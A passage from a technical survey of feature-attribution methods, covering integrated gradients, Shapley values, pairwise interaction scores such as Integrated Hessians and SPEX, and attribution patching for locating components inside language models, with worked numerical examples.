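| 3·x₁²·x₂ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3·x₁·x₂² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 216 | 180 | 170 |

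The IG scores have the same ratio as the features, 5 to 1, as the proportionality axiom requires. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this result a bit more principled.

They also show that if each feature's change is divided into k equal steps and every step is treated as a separate feature, the Shapley value approaches the IG attribution as k grows. For x₁·x₂² at (1,1), the Shapley values of x₁'s steps add up to (2k + 1)/(6k). This total is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches the IG share of 1/3. With many small steps in random order, the two features advance almost together, so the path stays close to the straight line that IG uses.

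When every feature in a term has the same power, the two methods agree on that term. In the study-room example from the first section, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, both methods assign 3⅔ to the book and ⅔ each to the desk and the lamp.

### Methods as rules for sharing out effects

Deng and colleagues describe fourteen attribution methods as rules for assigning Taylor terms to features. Grouping the terms by the features they contain splits the change in output into each feature's separate effect and the interactions among features. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing these fairly: a feature should get all of its own separate effect, an interaction should go only to the features that take part in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole interaction.

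IG and the Shapley value satisfy these principles, but occlusion doesn't, because it gives the full interaction to every feature involved. Occluding patches of an image does worse, since it can credit a pixel with an interaction that involves only its neighbors in the patch. Deng and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT's main rule also satisfies the principles and assigns the same shares as IG. The two methods can't assign the same shares for whole networks in general, because they gave different scores for one of the two equivalent ReLU networks discussed under IG.

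Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach the same breakdown without a Taylor series. They define the synergy of a group as the output when only that group leaves its baseline, minus the baseline output and the synergies of all smaller groups within it. For a pair, this is the four-corner difference from the first section. For a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁·x₂² with a zero baseline, the synergies are the four terms. They prove that, for groups of every size, synergies are the only complete list of effects that meets a few mild conditions. One condition is that a group gets zero if its members have no effect while all other features stay at the baseline.

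That condition makes sense if a feature's baseline value means that the feature is absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no such baseline, and that methods of this family may explain those models poorly. They also doubt that a single best rule exists, because different sets of reasonable axioms lead to different methods. Deng and colleagues' three principles are compatible with this view, since they allow any split among the interacting features, including one that gives everything to a single feature.

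### Different models with the same scores

Any set of complete scores also fits an additive model, meaning a model that is a sum of functions of one feature each. To construct one, spread each feature's score evenly over its change from the baseline. At (1,1), the IG scores of x₁ + x₁·x₂² are also the IG scores of

g = (4/3)·x₁ + (2/3)·x₂

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. For the Shapley scores, the matching model is (3/2)·x₁ + (1/2)·x₂. The same construction works for every model and input, so scores at one input cannot rule out that the features act separately.

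*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the model x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1,1,1), where each feature has a mean of zero. All three features get a Shapley value of 1, as they would in the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃. But setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second. *Shapley Sets* accepts the equal scores as a reasonable account of what each feature contributed, but argues that they misrepresent how the model behaves when someone changes x₂ or x₃.

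Comparing a feature's scores at different inputs can reveal an interaction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete and gives irrelevant features zero, it must assign the whole change in output to a single feature when the model depends only on that feature. If the method is also linear, each feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own value. For 2·x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a score of 1 at (1,1) and 2 at (1,2), although x₁ has not changed. No additive model could produce both scores. Methods that score pairs directly use this kind of comparison.

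Correlated data create another ambiguity. SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, includes the one from the previous section that averages only over examples sharing the input's known values. For features with a mean of zero and the input (1,1), three different situations give the same scores:

| Model and data | Average output, x₁ known | Average output, x₂ known | Output, both known | Interaction | Scores |
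|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, independent features | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 2·x₁·x₂, independent features | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 1 and 1 |
| x₁ + x₂, features always equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 and 1 |

In the second row, the features have an effect only together. In the third, either feature alone supplies all the information. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls these synergy and redundancy, and shows that SHAP scores don't distinguish between them. It also proves that SHAP can reliably test every claim about a class of models only if no model in the class has either kind of interaction.

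Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data as a practical check. If it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that data. If it doesn't, the analyst should be wary. Additive models, sometimes with a few pairwise terms, often match the best methods on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap on a task of classifying birds in photographs.

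Failing the check is more informative than passing it. The model in the third row would pass because it is additive, even though its scores don't show a redundancy. Matching accuracy is also weaker evidence than matching predictions, because two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different cases.

### When the choice of method matters little

If the slopes barely change between the baseline and the input, all these methods give similar scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound from the first section makes this precise for twice-differentiable models and for complete, linear methods that give zero to irrelevant features. With the slopes taken at the input and a baseline of zero, the scores from such a method equal gradient times input plus a remainder, whose size is at most

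L · d · M / 2

Here d is the number of features, and M is now the largest size of the Hessian when every feature lies between 0 and 1. L, which must be finite, limits how much the scores can change when the model's output changes slightly.

For x₁ + x₁·x₂², M is about 3.24 and L is 2 for the Shapley value at (1,1), so the bound is about 6.5, more than three times the change being explained. The Shapley scores are (3/2, 1/2) and gradient times input gives (2, 2), a straight-line distance of about 1.6. The theorem therefore allows substantial disagreement even in a simple model with an interaction.

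The condition on L also excludes IG. Suppose we add a small ripple, ε·sin(N(x₁ − x₂)), to a model. The ripple changes the output by at most ε, and leaves it unchanged on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), where x₁ equals x₂. But on that line its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are εN and −εN, so it adds εN to the first IG score and subtracts εN from the second. However small ε is, a large enough N can make these changes arbitrarily large. We can still bound the distance between IG and gradient times input directly, because a small Hessian keeps the average slope close to the slope at the input.

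Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. As the smoothing becomes finer, the scores approach those of the original network, but the second derivatives at the kinks grow without limit, and so does the bound. The bound is therefore of little use for a network with many kinks between the baseline and the input. They conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive because these axioms tie every method to gradient times input. In the example, however, gradient times input, IG and the Shapley value differ even in the ratio of the two scores.

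### Whether a summary needs to report interactions

The best defense of single-feature scores is that they are meant as a summary. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as a "forced linearization" of the model. Similarly, someone who divides a shared bill has to give each person an amount, even if part of the cost arose only because several people came together. Listing every effect would also be impractical for a model with many features.

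Single-feature scores can summarize an additive model without leaving anything out. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that Shapley-based explanations describe such models faithfully, and that more complex models need additional interaction terms. Many models have interactions, but the proportion is hard to estimate. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports them in about 71 percent of the explanations in its benchmark, but this figure is probably too high because its method also detected interactions in models that had none.

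The defense fails when people use the scores to decide what to change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a case in which each of d features gets the same share, f(x)/d, regardless of its value. A plain product with a zero baseline is also split equally. At the input (10, 0.1), x₁·x₂ equals 1 and each feature scores 1/2, but raising x₂ by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising x₁ by 0.1 increases it by 1 percent.

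Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between attribution, which divides up one prediction, and the effect of intervening on a feature. They regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. In the polluted population, for example, equal sharing attributes 0.233 of the fall in the growth rate to juvenile survival, but restoring juvenile survival alone would recover only 0.172.

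## Scores for pairs and groups of features

Giving pairs of features their own scores is one way to keep joint effects visible. The obvious candidate is the pair's term in the Taylor expansion, which multiplies the pair's off-diagonal Hessian entry by the changes in both features. For x₁·x₂ between (0,0) and (1,1), the entry is 1 everywhere, so the score is 1, which is the correct interaction.

### Why the Hessian fails on ReLU networks

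A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Within each piece the slopes are constant, so every second derivative is zero, and at the kinks between pieces the second derivatives don't exist. A single unit that acts as a logical AND shows the problem:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the whole output is an interaction. Yet the Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it is undefined.

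Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, get around this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The minus sign before βz in the paper's main text must be a mistake, since it would make the curve fall when it should rise. The larger β is, the more closely the curve follows the ReLU. Its second derivative is a bump around z = 0 with a height of β/4 and an area of 1. The slope now changes over a short interval instead of at a single point, so second derivatives can capture the change. The network keeps its weights without retraining. Networks that already use smooth units, such as the language model DistilBERT, don't need their units replaced.

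Smoothing changes the model slightly, however. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that it barely changes a network's outputs and first-order scores, but an interaction can change more. With β = 10, the AND unit outputs 0.07 instead of 0 at (1,0) and (0,1), because both points lie on the kink, and the interaction falls from 1 to 0.86. With β = 100, the interaction is 0.99, but the sharper bend requires more sample points. For a network with one layer, they derive an upper limit on the number of points needed, which grows with the square of β.

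Even with smoothing, the Hessian at the input is a poor measure of the interaction. At (1,1) the smoothed AND unit is well past its bend, so with β = 10 its second derivative is only about 0.0005. This is the saturation problem that led to integrated gradients, and the solution is again to average along a path.

### Integrated gradients applied twice

The IG score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much each feature contributed to that score. Janizek and colleagues answer by applying IG to the IG score, and call the result Integrated Hessians. Write φᵢ(x) for the IG score of feature i and Δᵢ for its change from the baseline. For a different feature j, the slope of φᵢ in xⱼ is

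∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ s · fᵢⱼ(x′ + sΔ) ds

The factor s appears because moving the input by a small amount moves a point a fraction s of the way along the line by only s times as much. Averaging this slope along the line from baseline to input, and multiplying by Δⱼ, gives the cross term:

Γᵢⱼ = Δᵢ Δⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ s·t · fᵢⱼ(x′ + s·t·Δ) ds dt

The self term Γᵢᵢ has the same form, plus an average of the first derivative, because xᵢ also appears in the factor Δᵢ. An IG score is zero at the baseline, so by completeness the terms Γᵢⱼ for a given i sum to φᵢ. All the terms therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′).

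For x₁·x₂ at (1,1) with a zero baseline, the mixed second derivative is 1 and the double integral of s·t is 1/4, so both cross terms are 1/4. Since the IG score of each feature is 1/2, each self term must also be 1/4. The two cross terms give the pair a total of 1/2. The other half of this pure interaction appears as individual effects of x₁ and x₂, although neither has any effect alone.

The same happens with other monomials. The IG score of feature i is the monomial times mᵢ/M, where mᵢ is the feature's power and M is the total power. Applying IG again makes each cross term a fraction mᵢmⱼ/M² of the monomial. The two cross terms together receive 4/9 of the interaction for x₁·x₂², but only about 2 percent for x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. As β grows, the AND unit's cross terms approach 0.17 each, so about 65 percent of its interaction goes to the self terms. Without smoothing, the Hessian formula gives cross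 terms of zero, and its scores sum to 0.31 instead of 1, so checking the sum would at least reveal the failure.

Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions. This is correct when the feature has no interactions, but not for the product. They also interpret Γᵢⱼ as the amount feature j contributed to the IG score of feature i, and this interpretation works better.

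Even with this leakage, pair scores can distinguish cases that single-feature scores cannot. Janizek and colleagues use a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. From a zero baseline, IG gives both features 0 whether both are off or both are on. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ matches XOR on all four inputs, and at (1,1) its self terms are 1/2 each and its cross terms are −1/2 each. The negative cross terms show that the features cancel each other. The sizes of these terms are still wrong, because each feature alone raises the output by 1 and the interaction is −2.

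### Keeping individual effects separate

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that stops pairwise interactions from leaking into the self terms. It calculates each feature's individual effect and each pairwise interaction from the model's outputs, using the four-corner difference. It then subtracts these effects from the model and applies Integrated Hessians only to the remainder, which contains interactions of three or more features. For x₁·x₂, the pair gets the full 1 and the self terms are zero.

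The remainder still leaks. Augmented Integrated Hessians treats the three-way term x₁·x₂·x₃² exactly as the original method does, giving part of it to single features. Two other methods assign the whole of a larger interaction to pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index divides it equally among the pairs within the group. Sum of Powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn introduce, gives more to pairs whose features have higher powers. At (1,1,1), with a zero baseline, the scores are:

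| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₃ alone | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, original or augmented | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Each row sums to 1, but none fully describes the function, since no pair has any effect while the third feature is at zero. Pair scores can't show a three-way interaction, much as single-feature scores can't show a pairwise one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend choosing a method based on its purpose. A method that assigns the whole interaction to pairs suits someone searching for strong pairs, but it can make a pair look important because of a third feature.

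### How well Integrated Hessians finds interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known interactions. In one experiment, the correct output was a sum of ten terms, one for each pair of five independent features, with coefficients of different sizes. They trained networks with smooth units and compared each method's ranking of the pairs with the true ranking. The local comparison ranked pairs separately for each input, and the global one ranked them by average size over all inputs.

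| Method | Products, global | Products, local | Minimum or maximum, global | Minimum or maximum, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

The numbers are rank correlations, so 1 means an identical ranking. Integrated Hessians did about as well as the Shapley interaction index, a game-theoretic method that averages a pair's effect over combinations of the other features. But neither method ranked the pairs well at individual inputs for minimum and maximum terms.

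The nearly perfect result for products can't be used to detect leakage, because with a zero baseline Integrated Hessians gives each pair exactly half of its product, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The near-zero result for the Hessian is also hard to interpret. Janizek and colleagues describe this method as the Hessian multiplied by the inputs, which would give the true contributions for a sum of products. The low correlation suggests that they used the Hessian alone, which doesn't reflect the feature values at each input.

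A second experiment used ten features and 20 of the 45 possible pairs. Janizek and colleagues removed interactions in the order each method ranked them, by multiplying the corresponding term in the training labels by random noise. They then retrained the network and measured its error, which should rise fastest if the largest interactions are removed first. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction, including products and maxima. They claim in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat every other method on all five, but in the appendix they report a tie with a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index.

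Integrated Hessians had a speed advantage when there were many features. In a test on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network, it was slower than most competing methods when there were 5 features, but with 500 features the sampled Shapley index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

The method also gave readable results on real text. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98 percent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A smaller convolutional network classified the sentence as negative and had mostly negative interactions, including one between "movie" and "bad". This may explain why DistilBERT was more accurate on the task (91 percent, compared with 82 percent).

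An interaction can result from saturation rather than from words changing each other's meaning. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four negative adjectives interacted positively with one another because the network was already 99.8 percent confident after "a bad movie" and each further adjective could add little.

In another application, a network used 12,362 measurements to predict how leukemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Janizek and colleagues found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, and additional data from outside the model were consistent with this. The result supports both the biology the network learned and the explanation of the network, but only for one pair of drugs.

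### Differences instead of derivatives

The four-corner difference uses only model outputs, so it works on ReLU networks without smoothing. For the AND unit, it gives the correct interaction of 1. With more than two features, the analyst must also decide what values to give the other features while measuring the pair. In the study-room example, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, desk and lamp have an interaction of 0 in a room without a book and 2 in a room with one.

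The Shapley-Taylor index averages over these contexts. It puts the features in random order, switches them one at a time from baseline to input, and stops just before the first member of the pair. The pair's score is the four-corner difference at that point, averaged over all orders. For desk and lamp, the book comes before both in one third of the orders, so the score is 2/3. The other two pairs also get 2/3, and the book alone gets 3. Baniecki and colleagues also mention Archipelago (2020), a method in this family that uses discrete versions of mixed partial derivatives.

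Calculating the Shapley-Taylor index exactly takes an output for every combination of features, which is about a million for 20 features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 features, fewer than the words in many sentences. Even a list of the possible groups soon becomes unmanageable:

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of any size |
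|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Measuring all the pairs from a single baseline is feasible. For 100 features, it takes one run of the model for the baseline, 100 for the single features and 4,950 for the pairs. But on a text of 100 words, the input to each run would contain at most two of the words, so the results would be weak evidence of how the words interact in the full text.

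### Sparse methods for long texts

SPEX can score groups of words in longer texts because it assumes that only a few groups matter. It replaces random-looking subsets of words with a placeholder, runs the model on each masked text, and searches for a short formula that predicts the outputs. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores words separately gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX finds that the two words form a double negative.

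The formula is a Fourier expansion, with a coefficient F(T) for each group of features T:

F(T) = average over all masks of ± f(mask)

The sign is plus if the mask hides an even number of the group's features and minus if it hides an odd number. For two features, the coefficient of the pair is

¼ · [f(both visible) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)]

which is a quarter of the four-corner difference. With more features, it is a quarter of that difference averaged over every way of masking the others.

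Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code from telecommunications to find the large coefficients without trying every group. They choose the masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. If only one coefficient in a bin is large, shifting the masks flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the features in its group. The code makes it possible to decode this pattern even when smaller coefficients add noise. The number of masks grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of features, for a fixed number of bins.

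Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that about 20,000 model runs for a 100-word text were still too many for large models. They added a second assumption, that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for its smaller subgroups. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, dropping one feature from an important group left another important group more than 80 percent of the time. Their method fits a series of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the coefficients from them. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs.

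Both projects measure accuracy by testing how well the formula predicts the model's output for new random masks. This is a stronger check than completeness because the terms of a Fourier expansion are orthogonal, so an error in one can't offset an error in another. If the predictions are accurate across all masks, the individual coefficients must be accurate too. Butler and colleagues report that their formulas predicted outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear formula with no interactions.

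The trees are likely to miss interactions like XOR. A tree chooses one feature at a time, and in XOR neither feature alone changes the average output, so neither is favored as the first choice. Products don't have this problem, since each factor changes the average output. It is unclear how often language models compute something like XOR, because the examples that support the assumption came from groups SPEX could already find.

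For 100 features, the approximate amounts of work compare as follows:

| Method | What it scores | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Four-corner differences | All pairs, with other features at the baseline | 5,051 runs |
| Exact Shapley-Taylor | All pairs, averaged over contexts | 10³⁰ runs |
| Integrated Hessians | All pairs, averaged along a line | 50 Hessians, or 5,000 backward passes |
| SPEX | The largest groups of any size up to about five | 20,000 runs |
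| ProxySPEX | The largest groups that the trees find | 1,300 to 5,300 runs |

The figure for Integrated Hessians assumes 50 sample points. Janizek and colleagues say this is often enough, although some problems need up to 300. The method also requires access to the model's gradients, whereas masking works even when users can only query the model.

### More than two features at a time

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats IG as an operator that turns one function into another and applies it repeatedly. Two applications give Integrated Hessians, and three give a score for every ordered triple of features. Summing the triple scores over one position gives the pair scores, and summing the pair scores over one position gives the IG scores.

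They tested this on 500 noisy observations of an eight-feature function that included the terms 3·x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₆·x₇·x₈. The third-order scores of a statistical model fitted to these data matched the structure of the true function. The scores can therefore locate interactions, but their size is harder to interpret because the leakage gets worse with each application. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1,1,1), three applications give the three-way group only 2/9 of its own interaction, while pairs get 2/3 in total and single features get 1/9 in total.

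*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* also explains a model of house prices in Taipei. Distance to a metro station, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly. But the model passes its result through an S-shaped curve, which creates interactions even between features that are only added together before the curve is applied. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the scale of the output. For example, a product of two positive numbers is attributed entirely to their interaction when the baseline is zero, but its logarithm is a sum with no interaction.

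Integrated Hessians varies both features when it explains the score of the first, which mixes the first feature's own effect with the interaction. Baniecki and colleagues avoid this with a meta-attribution, which keeps feature i at its input value and treats its score, from any attribution method, as the output to explain. The individual effect of i is its score when all other features are at the baseline. The Shapley value divides the rest of the score among the other features, giving the influence of each feature j on the score of i.

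For x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (1,1), the IG scores are 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. With x₂ at zero, the score of x₁ is 1, so x₂ contributes the remaining 1/3 to x₁'s score. With x₁ at zero, the score of x₂ is 0, so x₁ contributes all of x₂'s 2/3. The two contributions add up to the full interaction of 1, so none of it remains in the individual effects. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this sum always equals Sum of Powers when the original method is IG, and Shapley-Taylor when it is the Shapley value.

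The difference between 1/3 and 2/3 reflects how IG divides the interaction, and doesn't mean that x₁ acts more strongly on x₂ than the reverse. The method also doesn't correct errors in the scores it starts from. Applied to gradient times input, it gives contributions of 1 and 2, which sum to three times the true interaction.

Baniecki and colleagues tested meta-attributions on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. They combined four pictures into one image, named the four objects in the caption, and measured what share of the interaction score connected each word to the correct picture. Three methods that score words and image regions separately did no better than chance (0.25), because they can't connect a particular word to a particular region. The meta-attribution versions of these methods scored between 0.84 and 0.90. Two existing interaction methods, which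 are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86. For language models, Baniecki and colleagues offer only a few example prompts, which they describe as a qualitative showcase.

### A different baseline moves the interaction

Separate pair scores don't remove the dependence on the baseline that the first section found for x₁·x₂. To see where the interaction goes, let the input be (1,1) and the baseline (a, b). Writing each feature as its baseline value plus its change gives

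1 − ab = b(1 − a) + a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first two terms are the separate effects of x₁ and x₂, and the last is their interaction. In the table below, the model outputs 0 at every baseline, so the total to explain is always 1:

| Baseline | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction | Pair score from Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
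| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1/2 |

As the baseline for x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the score gradually shifts from the interaction to the individual effect of x₁, although the model is unchanged and its mixed second derivative is 1 throughout. The interaction between fertility and juvenile survival in the ecological example also depended on the baseline, changing sign when the baseline moved from the control to the polluted population.

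Janizek and colleagues also offer a version that averages over baselines from the training data. Separate pair scores make such averages easier to interpret. In the earlier example, with weights of 3/4 on the baseline (0,0) and 1/4 on (2,2), both features of the product had an average score of 0 at (1,1). Separating the interaction gives an average effect of −1/2 for each feature and an interaction of +1, which shows that both features matter despite their zero scores. Interactions can also cancel in an average. The interaction is −1 from the baselines (0,2) and (2,0), so averaging equally over all four baselines gives 0.

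Masking words also involves choosing a baseline. SPEX averages over which other words are visible, but it always replaces hidden words with the same placeholder, and a different placeholder could give different interactions. Baniecki and colleagues tried several ways of masking words for CLIP and found that their results still held.

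## Gradient attribution inside language models

To find which parts of a language model produce a behavior, researchers treat the model's components as the features. They take the baseline values from a second prompt instead of a placeholder word. A large model can have billions of components to score on a single prompt, so gradient estimates save far more computation than they do when the features are the words of the prompt. Their accuracy is also easier to check, because a researcher can change one component, run the model again and compare the result with the estimate.

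### Activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process the information at a single token. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit.

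A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The output to explain can be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Activation patching measures one component's effect on this output in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, called the clean prompt, and record the output.
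2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence with the names swapped, and record the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the contrasting run and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the first output from the new one.

A large change means the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. A component that handles only grammar gets an effect of about zero, because both prompts have the same grammar. The contrasting prompt is therefore a baseline, and replacing it with a prompt about different people or a different action changes what the effect measures.

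Like occlusion, this procedure needs a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once:

estimate = (contrasting activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the output at the clean activation)

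For example, suppose a head's activation is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the contrasting prompt, and the gradient on the clean run is (0.5, −0.3). The activation changes by (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.3. Two forward passes give every component's activations, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

In this form of attribution patching, the gradient is evaluated at the clean run, and the contrasting prompt is the baseline because it determines how far each activation moves. The method is gradient times input with a more meaningful baseline than zero and the sign reversed, since the patch moves from the input to the baseline.

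In the reverse procedure, called denoising, researchers run the contrasting prompt, restore one clean activation and measure how much of the behavior returns. The version above is called noising. The first-order estimate for denoising uses the gradient on the contrasting run, which moves the evaluation point to the baseline.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by the size of their estimates and then measuring the top ones with activation patching. This catches components whose estimates are too large, but it misses important components whose estimates are near zero, because they rank too low to be measured.

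### Saturated attention

One cause of such misses is saturation, the problem that also led to integrated gradients. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score.

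Suppose this function gives a weight of 0.998 for a score of 6 on the clean prompt and 0.5 for a score of 0 on the contrasting prompt. Patching the key lowers the weight by 0.498. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.015. For denoising, the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is a rise of 1.5, three times the true change.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly. They put the patched query or key through the softmax, then multiply the resulting change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. The first-order approximation then covers only the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. On Pythia-12B, the fix removed many of the misses among queries and keys.

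### Effects that cancel between paths

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5 percent too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

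Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The other ten passes give 0.0025 each. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 to correct for the component's own layer, which gives an average of 0.093. This is almost twice the true effect, but it is large enough for the component to be worth checking.

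The evidence that cancellation explains the misses is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose rankings GradDrop greatly improved. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if the direct and indirect paths cancel, but the third had no direct effect.

The full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the softmax fix. It also checks for components with large effects that it still missed, by patching random groups of low-ranked components together. If patching a group has little effect, the group probably contains no such component, unless other members happen to offset it.

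### Other changes to the gradient

IG can replace the single gradient with an average of gradients taken between the clean and contrasting activations. Moving one component at a time between these activations gives that component's isolated effect. Moving all components together needs only a few passes for the whole model, but each score then includes a share of the interactions between components.

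In the isolated version, a head's IG scores add up, by completeness, to the exact change in output when the head moves from its clean to its contrasting activation. For each head, activation patching measures the same change with one forward pass, whereas IG with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes. Isolated IG is therefore useful for studying the approximation, but it doesn't save time.

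Two methods from 2025 change the backward pass instead. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. GIM changes the gradient rule for softmax. When a patch lowers the attention to one token, softmax shifts the weight to other tokens. These tokens may supply the same information, hiding the patch's effect. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation.

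### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error of an estimate from the Taylor expansion along one component's patch. Write δ for the change in the component's activation and H for the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation on the clean run. The error is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the curvature of the output in the direction of the patch. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling the length of the patch can therefore make the remainder eight times as large.

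Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ without building the whole Hessian. This takes one more backward pass than attribution patching. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate gives the corrected one.

For long patches, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, calculates a new gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the estimated changes. This lowers the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the attention example, five steps are enough for an accurate answer:

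| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| One HVP correction | −0.059 |
| Five steps with HVP corrections | −0.488 |
| Activation patching | −0.498 |

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

A score near 0 means that curvature at the clean activation barely matters. A score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the attention example, the score of 3 correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, although the actual error is 33 times the estimate.

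On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 identified 89 percent of the estimates with errors above 50 percent. It flagged 40 percent of all components, and about a third of those had errors that large. The score worked much better for the three quarters of components with the longest patches.

Zhang and Wang suggest calculating the score for every component and correcting only those above the threshold, which they say kept 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. It is unclear how this reduces computation, because the numerator of the score already contains the correction. Once the score has been calculated, adding the correction takes no extra work. The score seems more useful for choosing components for the multi-step version or for activation patching.

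### Where the curvature comes from

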